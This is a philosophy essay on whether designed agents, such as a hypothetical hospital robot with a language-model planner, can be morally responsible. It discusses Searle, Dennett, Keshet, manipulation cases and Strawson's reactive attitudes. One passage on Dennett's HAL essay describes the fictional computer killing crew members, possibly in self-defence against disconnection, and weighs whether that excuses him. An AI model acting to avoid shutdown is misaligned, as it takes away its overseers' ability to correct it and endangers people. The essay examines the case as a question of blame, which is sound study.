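Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible only for actions that come from their own mechanism. A robot could therefore respond well to reasons and still not be responsible, because its planner belongs, in the relevant sense, to its engineers. The worry may be that the planner's states mean nothing to the robot, so that "this man needs help" is only the engineers' label for a set of numbers. Or it may be that, although the robot understands the man's need, it wants to help him only because engineers gave it that desire. A woman who grew up in a cult might face the second objection but not the first, because she understands what she wants even though others arranged for her to want it.

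### Searle on borrowed meaning

Intentionality is the property of being about something. It is derived when a state has its meaning only because designers or users give it that meaning, and intrinsic when the state has meaning for the system itself, however others interpret it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, contrasts a thermometer that reads 22°C with a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but the thermometer is only malfunctioning if the room is not at 22°C, because its reading is about the temperature only to the people who use it.

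John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program could never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, using an English rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that came in. People outside would take him for a Chinese speaker, but he wouldn't understand a word. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, Searle says that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of those who program and use them. But he regarded people as machines that think, and allowed that an artificial machine might think too if it duplicated the causes of thought in the brain.

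The hospital robot has a camera and wheels, but Searle argued that a camera would not connect a system's symbols to the world, because it would only send more symbols into the room. His argument fits the robot's planner quite well, because other software turns the images into text before the planner receives them. But the planner is only one part of the robot, just as Searle is only one part of the room, and critics have long replied that the whole system might understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

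If Searle is right, premise 2 is false, even if it also requires effective inner states. Engineers might show that the robot drives on when they suppress its "person needs help" features. Searle could accept this result and still deny that the features represent anything to the robot.

### The vending machine and the survival robot

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, replied that human thoughts have no more intrinsic meaning than a machine's states do. He begins with an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. It sometimes goes into Q when someone inserts a worthless metal disc, and we call that a mistake. If someone moves the machine to Panama, it will accept quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same metal blanks and which standard vending machines can't tell from quarters. If the Panamanian owner chose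 the machine for this purpose, Q now indicates a quarter-balboa and accepting an American quarter has become the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

Searle and others who believe in intrinsic intentionality can agree with all this, because they think a vending machine's states mean only what people take them to mean. They think a person's thoughts are different. Suppose a man looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse, and we then take him, without his knowledge, to a planet whose animals look exactly like horses but belong to another species. In their view there is a fact about what he is thinking when he sees one of these animals, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that for the man, as for the machine, no deeper fact settles what a state means when its function leaves that open.

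Dennett's main support for this is a second story. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself put to sleep in a capsule until 2401 and build a large robot to carry and protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and bargain with other robots that are after the same supplies. Since you can't foresee its circumstances, you have to let it form its own plans. Some of these may take a century, and another robot may even talk it into abandoning you. Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything. But Dennett argues that, on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, people are also survival machines, built to preserve their genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because it was built to serve something else, ours is derived too.

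Dennett acknowledges a difficulty here. You had plans for your robot, but genes have no plans and natural selection has no foresight. A follower of Searle can say that derived meaning has to come from a mind, so human meaning can't derive from genes. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) likewise argues that, for the contents of thoughts, Dennett fails to show either that humans have only derived intentionality or that original and derived intentionality are the same.

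That reply defends human meaning but makes it harder to deny meaning to machines. If a process without a mind can give a brain state its meaning by selecting it for what it indicates, perhaps training can do the same for a state in the robot. Fred Dretske shared Searle's view of existing computers but accepted something like this. According to Dennett, he thought an artefact could not have original intentionality when first made but could acquire it by learning from its surroundings.

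Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske would need a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the period in which it can be mistaken, and that any such line would be arbitrary for an animal. The objection has less force against many language models, because their developers stop adjusting the weights before deploying the model. It is still unclear which meaning the training would fix. Dennett describes a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. The signal from its eye is wrong if it means "fly" but right if it means "small dark moving spot". When the robot stops for an electrician who is reaching for a socket, its state is mistaken if it means "person in need" but correct if it means "person lying still". We could choose between these meanings by asking what the state is for. But engineers usually determine what a robot's states are for, so Searle's followers could say that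 the meaning is still borrowed from the engineers.

### Keshet's argument about transformers

Keshet applies Searle's distinction to transformers, the kind of neural network that most language models use. His argument is as follows:

- Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency.
- Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
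- Such agency constitutes the form of free will that matters to responsibility.
- Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, and so lack this form of free will.
- Therefore, transformer-based systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

In Keshet's view, we hold agents responsible for actions that express what they stand for and that they can justify or disown. Keshet gives the example of a promise. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed herself to, and if she breaks it, she can recognise and admit that the failure was hers. A system whose states mean something only to observers would have no point of view from which to do this.

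Keshet's conclusion follows without the claim about free will, but that claim shows that he isn't relying on determinism. He says that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on an absence of causes. In reply to the compatibilist, he accepts these standards and argues that language models fail to meet them.

His argument therefore depends almost entirely on his account of transformers. He describes them as mapping an input to a probability for each possible next word, then choosing a word at random according to those probabilities. In his view, the mapping reflects statistical regularities in language, and nothing in the process evaluates reasons or endorses a result.

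### From statistics to the absence of reasons

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but the draw is only the last step and may matter very little. Suppose the robot's planner gives "stop" a probability of 0.98 when a man needs help and 0.03 when a sack of laundry is in the way. The draw determines whether the robot does something unusual, but the difference between the two probabilities comes from how the planner processes the scene. If the engineers set the planner to always take the most probable option, which Keshet counts as a sampling method, the robot will stop for the man every time and never for the laundry. No randomness remains, but we still don't know whether reasons guided the planner.

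Calling a system's process a statistical mapping doesn't settle whether the system acts for reasons, because a lookup table could have the same mapping as a planner whose stops depend on a state that represents need. A complete list of probabilities for human movements wouldn't show that nobody acts for reasons, so calling a machine's process statistical doesn't show, without further argument, that the machine isn't guided by reasons.

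Keshet bases part of that argument on how developers train these systems. A transformer learns to predict the next word of human text, and during training it always receives the actual preceding words rather than its own guesses. He concludes that it learns without generating anything by itself or correcting itself, and says that "sampling is not used during training".

This is accurate for the first stage of training but not for training as a whole. Developers usually go on to use reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs are scored and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For example, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had the model write a group of answers to each question, scored them, and made the better ones more probable, so the model learned from samples of its own distribution. Keshet explicitly extends his argument to reasoning models,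 which developers commonly train this way.

The two kinds of training can lead to different results. Suppose that in stories about hospital errands, seven porters in ten walk past a fallen patient. Training on the next word pushes the model towards giving "walks past" a probability of 0.7, matching the text. Suppose engineers then let the robot's planner act in thousands of simulated corridors, and give it 1 point for stopping and 0 for driving on. Its average score equals its probability of stopping, so this training pushes that probability from 0.3 towards 1, however often porters walk past in the stories. The finished planner reflects both what people tend to write and what earned points.

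Correcting this error weakens Keshet's case but doesn't refute his conclusion. A thermostat could also adjust itself to earn points, and nobody would say that it had come to understand warmth. The correction removes only the suggestion that training could have shaped a transformer to respond only to patterns in language. Keshet still needs the claim that the states that produce the system's behavior have no meaning for the system, which returns to Searle's argument.

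*Beyond Personhood* (2024) sketches a case for the other side, in which a language model faces a morally significant choice between two texts whenever someone prompts it. On this view, the model can perhaps judge which text is better, and it controls which one it produces. This argument is also too hasty, because a model may be able to judge that one text is better without that judgement affecting what it writes. The robot that rated stopping as the better option and then drove on had the same problem.

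Keshet makes a better point about ownership when he notes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. He goes too far in denying that it has any capacity to reconcile them, since two of the models in Morgan Porter's experiment proposed changing their principles when she asked them to look for inconsistencies. But a proposal that has no effect on the next conversation is not much of a commitment. Fischer and Ravizza make the related claim that a mechanism becomes someone's own when she comes to see herself, on the basis of suitable evidence, as the source of what it does and a fair target of praise and blame. The robot would need some lasting view of its past actions, not just a log entry that begins with "I", and that view would have to affect how it acted later, for instance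 after staff criticised it for a late delivery.

His reply to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, is less convincing. He says equivalent input-output behaviour doesn't make a system's states meaningful for it. Most functionalists agree, because causal roles also include how inner states affect one another. He adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic significance, but this is the claim functionalists deny.

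### Manipulated people

The objection about aims doesn't depend on any of this. It comes from a debate about people whose desires someone else has arranged.

In Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In every case he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He has no irresistible desire to kill, he can usually regulate his actions by moral reasons, and he approves of his motives.

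1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning directly while he makes the decision.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and this leads him to kill White.
3. His family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists control him directly, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. It shouldn't matter, for example, whether the programming happened seconds or decades before the killing. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary deterministic case either, and that compatibilism is false. This is an objection to premise 4 of the main argument, the claim that being a determined mechanism doesn't exclude moral responsibility.

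Alfred Mele's zygote argument has the same target. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws, so she assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, that will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about after careful and rational deliberation. Ernie doesn't seem responsible. But the only difference between his egg and any other in a deterministic universe is that somebody planned what would come of it. If that difference is irrelevant, nobody in such a universe is responsible.

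Compatibilists can give what Gudmunsen, following Michael McKenna, calls a hard-line or a soft-line reply. Those who take the hard line accept that Plum and Ernie are responsible. They can argue for this by working through Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting from the conviction that an ordinary person is responsible and finding no difference that would excuse the others. Those who take the soft line accept that Plum and Ernie are not responsible but attribute this to their history, so ordinary people who merely live in a deterministic world can still be responsible.

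### Hakli and Mäkelä's comparison with robots

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä point out that soft-line replies count against holding robots responsible. They observe that most arguments against responsible robots rest on the claim that robots lack some capacity, such as suffering or higher-order thought. Roboticists then reply that the next generation will have it. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by supposing a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects on its values, and adopts those it finds best supported by reasons. They argue that this robot may still not be responsible, because it matters how it acquired these capacities.

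Hakli and Mäkelä base their argument on another of Mele's examples. Ann is a philosopher who has always worked twelve hours a day and values doing so. Beth is more relaxed, until her dean hires people to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Afterwards, Beth works as hard as Ann and endorses her new life just as fully, but she doesn't seem autonomous in the way Ann is. If their present psychology is the same, the difference must be in their history. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering resembles what happened to Beth. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument in a stronger form, concluding that robots' history would deprive them of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

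Beth is an imperfect comparison because the dean's people overrode values she already had, and she would have objected had she known, while the robot had no earlier values for its engineers to override. Ernie is a closer match because he had no earlier values to override either. But Diana foresaw everything he would do, whereas the hospital's engineers had never considered a choice between helping a fallen man and delivering urgent medicine.

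Hakli and Mäkelä also tell a story that weakens their own case. A strict military father raises his son to share his values, and the son becomes a mercenary. After some years the son begins to question his work, rejects nearly everything his father taught him, and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä wonder whether anyone could even imagine a robot doing this. But they later grant their robot the ability to examine its values and adopt better ones, so it could presumably change as the son did. It is hard to see why the son's activism should be his own and the robot's not. They could say that the engineers also chose the standards by which the robot judges its values, but the son must have acquired his standards from somewhere too.

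Gudmunsen discusses a related argument by Bartek Chomanski, who thinks programmers are manipulative if they build artificial people to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans, because the programmers have effectively chosen a life for someone else. Even if he is right, this is mainly a reason to blame the programmers. Parents who bring up a daughter solely to take over the family shop may wrong her, but if she later cheats a customer, we can still blame her for it.

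### History and present structure

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account that ignores how an agent came to have its desires. In his 1971 example, two drug addicts both want the drug and take it. One wishes that this desire would not move him to act, so he takes the drug against his own will. The other is glad to have the desire and wants to act on it. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict makes the desire his own by identifying with it, and that its origin is irrelevant to his responsibility. Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it.

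On this account, the engineers would have to find out how the robot is organised now. Suppose that it wants to deliver medicines and wants patients to come to no harm, and that it stops whenever the second desire is stronger. If it has only these desires, it is a wanton, whatever its origin. To satisfy Frankfurt's condition, it would also need some attitude to the desires themselves, such as wanting its concern for patients to prevail over its desire to deliver on time. If that attitude helped to produce the stop, the robot would satisfy the condition even if its engineers had installed the attitude on purpose. Frankfurt would say the same about Beth. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept, which is the main reason for adding a historical condition.

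Watson agrees with Frankfurt that history doesn't matter. He argues that if another agent's deliberate control over what someone does undermines her freedom, then determination by the natural world must undermine it too. Dennett similarly treats engineers and natural selection alike in his account of meaning. People who think history matters can object that selection has no intentions and therefore can't manipulate anyone.

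Gudmunsen defends a historical condition of this sort, on which an agent lacks autonomy over an action if the action's "causal source" is something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor most reliably connected with the action across a range of circumstances. For Ernie, this is Diana's plan, since he would have acted differently if she had wanted something else. Most design undermines autonomy by this test, but Gudmunsen suggests that designers could avoid this by letting artificial agents evolve, so that their actions had their source in evolutionary forces instead of the designers' choices.

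Two versions of the hospital robot show how much training could matter. One learned from ordinary text to care about patients, which its engineers neither intended nor noticed. The other was rewarded by its engineers for stopping in simulated corridors. If they had rewarded driving on, it would have driven on in almost any corridor, so their choice looks like the causal source of its stopping.

| Account | Robot that learned from text to stop | Robot that engineers rewarded for stopping |
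|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's account | Responsible only if it identifies with the desire it acts on | Responsible only if it identifies with the desire it acts on |
| Hakli and Mäkelä's argument | Probably not responsible, because engineers produced its capacities | Probably not responsible, because engineers produced its capacities |
| Gudmunsen's historical condition | Possibly responsible, because no engineer's choice controls whether it stops | Probably not responsible, because the engineers' choice controls whether it stops |

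These verdicts assume that the robot meets every other condition for responsibility. They also show that reinforcement learning weakens Keshet's argument, because it makes the planner less like a record of human text, but strengthens the other objection, because it gives the engineers more control over what the robot wants.

The robot that learned from text may not pass the test, because people wrote the text. If the scattered choices of millions of writers count as other agents' actions, the robot fails. But then so might anyone whose concern for the sick came from parents, teachers and books. To avoid this, the condition has to be about control by particular agents, not human influence in general.

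Zacharus Gudmunsen argued more generally in 2025 that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Each of the main replies to cases like Ernie's leaves room for such agents, but some place much stricter limits on how designers may build them. A hard-line reply requires only that designers give the agent the right present structure, while a soft-line reply also requires them to avoid controlling what it will do. Gudmunsen's claim can't hold on Pereboom's view, which is that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible in the sense at issue, but on that view a designed agent is no less responsible than anyone else.

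This is a good answer to the claim that being designed always rules out responsibility, but it doesn't show that any existing machine is responsible. On the historical view, manufacturers also face an awkward choice, because the more closely a hospital's engineers control how a robot behaves around patients, as safety would normally require, the weaker the case for holding the robot itself responsible.

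### What accepting the intentional stance would change

The objection about meaning requires rejecting the constitutive reading of the intentional stance, on which there is no further question about whether a predictable robot's beliefs mean anything to it. Keshet replies to Dennett that attributions of belief are predictive and pragmatic and don't show that a system has intrinsic intentionality. This reply states the instrumental reading, at least for machines, but gives no argument against the constitutive one. The indicator reading is compatible with the objection, because a follower of Searle could accept successful prediction as evidence of belief in animals and people but say that, in a machine, the program already explains the success.

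The objection about aims would remain even if everyone accepted the intentional stance. Beth is as predictable as Ann, and the same beliefs and desires explain what each of them does. Hakli and Mäkelä grant that their robot has real beliefs and desires. Their objection even seems to require them, since something that cannot have desires, such as a thermometer, cannot be manipulated into having the wrong ones. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether an agent's history matters to its responsibility, a question philosophers disputed about people long before anyone applied it to robots. If history does matter, an inquiry into the robot's stop would need its training records as well as its controller's log. The manufacturer could explain how the robot got its aims far more completely than anyone could explain how a person's upbringing shaped theirs.

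## Responsibility as a practice of holding one another to account

The woman who received her medicine late may be angry with the robot before anyone has examined its planner or training records. Her anger may fade when a nurse tells her about the man on the floor. P. F. Strawson thought philosophers should start from reactions like these and ask when they are appropriate. An account of responsibility that starts from how people hold one another to account may seem not to need premise 2, because it makes no claim about how successful prediction could show that a system acts for reasons.

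### Strawson's two kinds of excuse

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which Watson reprints, Strawson observes that people care a great deal about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. You also feel grateful to someone who meant to help you, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit you. Resentment and gratitude are reactive attitudes.

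Strawson connects personal reactive attitudes, such as resentment, with two other groups of attitudes. We feel indignation when someone shows ill will towards other people, and we feel guilt or obligation because of what others can demand of us. He thinks these attitudes normally occur together. A man who resented every slight against himself, but never felt indignant on anyone else's behalf, would treat himself as the only person with a claim to regard.

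Some excuses, such as "he didn't know", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative", show that an injury did not express ill will. We still think the person owes us good will, and we would resent him if he later injured us on purpose. Other excuses, such as "he's only a child" or "his mind is deranged", give us reason to stop expecting good will of him. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, regarding him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. Strawson says that we can fight or negotiate with such a person, but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

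The nurse might offer either kind of excuse for the robot. If she says that it had to stop because a man needed help, she implies that it meant the woman no harm and that we could have resented it if it had. If she says that it's only a machine, she implies that resentment was never appropriate, and someone who accepts this has little reason to care whether the robot meant well.

Strawson's compatibilism follows from how these excuses work. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone who causes an injury was ignorant or pushed, and it can't imply that everyone is psychologically abnormal. We take the objective attitude towards a severely deluded patient because he can't take part in ordinary relationships, not because we have discovered that his behaviour is determined in some way that his doctor's is not.

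We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary people, for example to get relief from a demanding friend, but Strawson thinks we can't keep it up for long. He finds it practically inconceivable that believing in determinism could lead us to take this attitude towards everyone all the time. If we did have a choice, he says, we should make it by weighing what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. This supports premise 4, because it means being a determined mechanism would not by itself make it inappropriate to resent the robot.

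### Whether a robot can show ill will

Reactive attitudes depend on what the other agent meant by its action, so Strawson's account doesn't avoid the dispute about beliefs. Suppose a delivery robot drives past a woman who has fainted, and her family resent its indifference. If its planner registered that she needed help and ranked the delivery above her, we could reasonably say that it disregarded her. If dirt on the camera hid her, the robot has the excuse of ignorance. But if nothing in the robot represents anyone's needs, it was no more indifferent to her than a falling tile would be, because indifference requires more than a lack of concern.

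Gratitude raises the same problem. The man on the corridor floor may be grateful to the robot for stopping. If he learns that the obstacle rule had cut the power before the planner could act, he has just as much reason to be glad it stopped, but no reason to thank it. Whether his gratitude is appropriate depends on the robot's motivating reason. Strawson's account therefore narrows the dispute about beliefs to whether a particular action expressed regard or disregard. That question is easier to settle for someone who accepts the constitutive reading than for someone who thinks good prediction is only evidence of inner states.

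A follower of Strawson could object to this demand for justification. Strawson held that the whole framework of reactive attitudes comes with human society and neither needs nor permits a justification from outside. He compared it to our habit of drawing conclusions about the future from the past, which we never chose and couldn't give up. But we can ask whether to resent a robot without questioning the whole framework. Strawson accepted that we can criticise and revise particular attitudes within it, and that includes asking whether to extend them to machines.

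Strawson's remarks on children suggest how such an extension might happen. Parents treat a small child partly as someone to train and partly as someone to reason with, and the balance shifts towards reasoning as the child grows up. In his phrase, "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". Telling off the robot could be a rehearsal in this sense only if the robot might eventually understand what it had done wrong.

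### How people react to robots

Experiments suggest that people already extend some of these reactions to machines. In "Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?" (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, the robot misjudged the student's performance in a game, which cost the student a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held the robot morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more accountable than they would a vending machine.

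In two online experiments reported in 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked a total of 316 participants to judge a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more when it didn't make it. People therefore seem willing to blame robots, but don't simply apply the standards they use for one another.

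These results describe how people react to robots but don't establish whether those reactions are fitting. Operators hidden from the students controlled Kahn's robot, so any attitude behind its mistake was theirs. People can also react with hostility without making a judgement about the target's moral standing. After watching a documentary about an American Nazi, Watson loathed the man but did not regard him as someone with whom he could have a moral discussion. Anger at a robot is therefore weak evidence that even the angry person considers it a member of the moral community.

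### Dennett's conditions of personhood

Dennett thought responsibility requires the personal stance, but his 1973 article left open what would qualify something for that stance. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), he distinguishes a person in the metaphysical sense, who is an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent, from a person in the moral sense, who is an agent with rights and responsibilities. He argues for six necessary conditions of being a person in the moral sense.

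| Condition | What it would require of the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Rationality | It acts sensibly in view of its information and goals |
| Mental states such as belief and desire | We can explain its behaviour by attributing them |
| A stance that others take towards it | People can successfully treat it as a rational agent |
| Reciprocity | It can treat people as having beliefs and desires |
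| Verbal communication | It can mean something by what it says to a nurse |
| A special kind of consciousness | It knows what it is doing and can question its own motives |

Dennett thinks anything that meets one of the first three conditions meets all three. They are very easy to meet, since he thinks even a potted ivy that grows around a corner because it "wants" more light meets them in a small way. Each later condition depends on the ones before it.

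Reciprocity requires higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires. In Dennett's example, a dog scratched at the front door, and when her owner got up to let her out, she ran back and took his chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But she may only have learned that he gets up when she scratches, in which case she needed no beliefs about his mind. Likewise, the robot may call staff only because calls bring nurses. If a nurse wrongly thinks the man is asleep and the robot finds a new way to correct her, we have more reason to say that it has a belief about her belief.

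Dennett relies on Paul Grice's theory of meaning to explain verbal communication. If a father leaves out china that his daughter has broken so that his wife will see it, he gives his wife a belief about their daughter but doesn't tell her anything, because his plan would work even if she never realised he had one. To tell her something, he must intend her to respond partly because she recognises that he wants her to. Dennett concludes that typing commands into a computer isn't communication in this sense, because the commands work without the machine recognising anyone's intention.

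The last condition connects these abilities to blame. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, Dennett says that a person is responsible for an action only if she was aware of it under the relevant description. The robot might know that it is stopping but not that it is delaying an urgent medicine. It would then not have delayed the medicine intentionally, though we might still hold it responsible for a result it ought to have foreseen. Awareness matters because a person must know what she is doing to explain her reasons, and she must be able to exchange reasons before anyone can argue her out of a bad course of action. Dennett also connects this condition with Frankfurt's idea that people want some of their desires, and not others, to guide their actions. He thinks a person changes her own desires by offering herself arguments, threats or bribes, much as she would try to change someone else's.

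Dennett doesn't require a system to represent its higher-order attitudes internally. A bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a fox from her nest counts as wanting the fox to believe something false, even if she never thinks about the fox's mind. But he says persuading oneself can happen only in episodes of conscious thought. So by his own standards, we can't show that a robot is a person in the moral sense by successfully predicting its behavior from outside.

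Dennett also does not think that the six conditions are sufficient for personhood. He regards personhood as an ideal that people only approximate, so any threshold would be arbitrary. He even claims that evidence that someone knowingly did wrong is also a reason to doubt that they are a person. This claim follows from his view that persons, by definition, tend to treat one another justly. The claim is a good reason to question that view, since we blame an ordinary selfish liar precisely because he understands what he is doing.

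### Deep Blue and HAL

Dennett (1997) returned to these conditions in *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?*, an essay about the spaceship computer that kills four astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The essay begins with the legal idea of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. The law may find a guilty mind in someone's purposes, beliefs or negligence, even if they don't feel guilty.

Dennett compares HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He credits Deep Blue with the win because the computer, not its designers, found the winning moves. We may congratulate the designers too, just as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when he wins. But Deep Blue could hardly deserve blame, because it could not have thought of cheating and nothing else it could do at the chessboard would have been morally wrong.

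To be a candidate for moral responsibility, a computer would need to perceive and act in the wider world, where it could help or injure people. It would need to know enough about human life to understand people's situations at least a little. Dennett thinks the practical way to acquire this knowledge is through years of learning with a body, although programmers could in principle write it all in by hand. Above all, the computer would need higher-order intentionality, because only then could it examine and criticise its own policies. Deep Blue avoided searching the same moves twice, but this was a fixed part of its design, and it couldn't discuss or reconsider how it played.

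HAL appears to meet these conditions. He notices that a problem is unlike any he has met before, and complains that he can't rid himself of a suspicion about the mission. Dennett still considers several excuses for him. HAL may have suffered something like an emotional breakdown. His training may have been closer to brainwashing, which would excuse him if it left him unable to respond to new reasons. Or he may have killed in self-defence, since the crew planned to disconnect him and he may not have known they could reverse this. We consider the same excuses for people, and Dennett looks for the same facts about HAL's mind that we would look for in a person's.

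Unlike Deep Blue, the hospital robot can discuss its own decisions fluently, because its planner is a language model. But such talk meets Dennett's condition only if the robot's criticism of its own policies can also change them.

### Delarivière's responsibility strategy

In *Artificial Free Will*, Delarivière draws heavily on Dennett and argues that this ability matters because it allows blame to have good effects. He is a utilitarian and thinks that all significant moral arguments are ultimately about consequences. When someone behaves harmfully, a community can destroy, isolate, punish or reward the culprit, among other things, and in his view it should choose whichever response does the most good for the least harm and trouble. His "responsibility strategy" is to hold the culprit responsible. He considers this the best option by that standard for agents that can respond to it, either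 because praise and blame affect them emotionally or because they understand why they are being praised or blamed. With some agents, it's enough to explain why they should have acted differently.

Holding someone responsible thus resembles taking a further stance, since its results justify it, much as successful prediction justifies taking the intentional stance. Delarivière uses the same idea to explain what it means that someone could have done otherwise. A man chained to a desk would leave if he weren't chained, but blame can't remove the chain. If he instead stayed because he had forgotten a promise, blaming him might help him remember the next one. In Delarivière's sense, he could have left only if holding him responsible can bring about such a change.

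Suppose the hospital wants to stop its robot from driving past people who need help. Managers could take it out of service, or engineers could install an update that changes its priorities. Staff could also explain to the robot why it should have stopped and let it apply the explanation to cases they hadn't mentioned. Delarivière says that a software update, however effective, is not quite the responsibility strategy. For the strategy to work, a reason the robot accepts in conversation has to affect its planning more widely. A robot that apologises and makes the same mistake again is using what programmers call a kludge, a trick that makes a system look more sophisticated than it is. Delarivière thinks that kludges can always be detected from their performance. That may be true of any kludge we could build, but a complete lookup table could never be detected this way.

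Strawson had already criticised defending blame only as a useful way to control behaviour. He agreed that blame has useful effects, but held that our practices "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them". When the woman's daughter complains to the hospital, she is trying to improve its deliveries, but she also thinks that someone has wronged her mother. Delarivière could reply that he is justifying the practice of blame, not describing the daughter's thoughts. But his justification could succeed even if no one had wronged her mother, so it can't show that the daughter is right.

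### Hage on attributing responsibility

The legal theorist Jaap Hage reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by a more sceptical route. He separates causal responsibility for an act from liability for it, and his argument about both runs roughly as follows:

1. Science gives us no reason to think that intentions and free will, as people experience them, influence physical events.
2. So we don't discover agency and responsibility in the world, but attribute them to one another.
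3. We can attribute them to anything, as people have done with gods, animals and organisations.
4. So there is no obstacle in principle to attributing them to machines, and we should ask whether doing so is desirable.

The first step resembles Malcolm's argument about intentions and is open to the same reply, that a sufficient physical cause doesn't stop a representation from making a difference. The inference to the last step is also too quick, because an attribution that depends on human practices can still have conditions that the facts fail to meet. Hage compares responsibility to the law's treating a daughter as the owner of her dead parent's house. But the daughter doesn't own the house if she forged the will, however desirable it would be for her to have it.

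Hage also attacks the compatibilist idea that people deserve blame because they had the capacity to act differently. He argues that having this capacity means that there is a possible situation in which the person does act differently, and which situations are possible depends on which facts we keep the same. In his example, Claude causes a car accident because his children are quarrelling on the back seat. If we keep every fact the same, then either the accident had to happen or it was a matter of chance, and Claude doesn't deserve blame in either case. If we keep his driving skills the same but ignore the distraction, we can say that he could have avoided the accident. But Hage thinks that in choosing to ignore the distraction we have already judged that it doesn't excuse him, so his capacity can't justify that judgement.

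An example that Delarivière takes from Dennett suggests an answer. A parked car can reach 50 kilometres an hour. When we say this, we keep the engine the same and vary what the driver does. We choose which facts to vary, but we still have to find out whether the car can reach that speed, and a car with a broken engine can't. Fischer and Ravizza's test likewise keeps the robot's planner the same and varies the reasons. Hage is right that such facts don't by themselves show that anyone deserves blame. A compatibilist still has to argue that deserving blame depends on this capacity rather than on the power to act differently when every fact is the same.

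Hage rejects desert, so he thinks that holding someone liable can be justified only by its results. Liability may influence an agent's future behaviour, influence other agents, or satisfy people who want wrongdoers to bear the consequences. Holding a simple trading program liable would achieve little. A developer who expected her program to be liable might design it to be more careful, and a more advanced program might take its own liability into account, though Hage knew of no working system that did so. He concludes that there is no fundamental objection to making machines liable, but that it may be more effective to make programmers or users liable instead.

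His proposal depends on the kind of fact he calls a matter of attribution. To know whether liability would influence the robot, we need to know how it would behave in situations that haven't happened. If the hospital can find this out, at least some claims about capacities are more than products of the practice of blame.

### Three objections to blaming for its results

If good results justify blame, they might justify blaming an innocent technician because her public disgrace would make other technicians more careful. Delarivière can answer that the responsibility strategy applies only to agents whose own decisions caused the harm. He could add that blaming her probably wouldn't be useful for long, because people have less reason to behave well once they learn that innocence won't protect them. But this doesn't explain the main objection to blaming her, which is that she did nothing wrong.

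Blame may also seem pointless if its target can't care. Strawson says that we tend to take the objective attitude towards people wholly incapable of guilt or a sense of obligation. Dennett replies that we don't excuse cold-blooded murderers for their lack of emotion, and that *Star Trek*'s unemotional Spock could have a guilty mind in the legal sense. Delarivière likewise accepts that an agent can respond to blame by understanding its purpose. If criticism lastingly changed a robot's priorities, the robot could care in this weaker sense.

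The title of Dong An's "Artificial reactive attitudes" (2025) refers to a further possibility, that machines might have such attitudes themselves. To have a counterpart of guilt, a robot would have to become less likely to drive past people and also treat its earlier failure as a reason to do something for the woman it left on the floor. Whether such a counterpart could replace the feeling depends on the unresolved dispute about consciousness. Dennett's and Delarivière's replies defend criticizing a robot better than they defend resenting it. Telling a robot what it did wrong makes sense if it will act on what it hears. But Strawson says that resentment and indignation involve withdrawing some of our good will and being readier to let the offender suffer, which has little point if the robot can't suffer or lose anything that matters to it.

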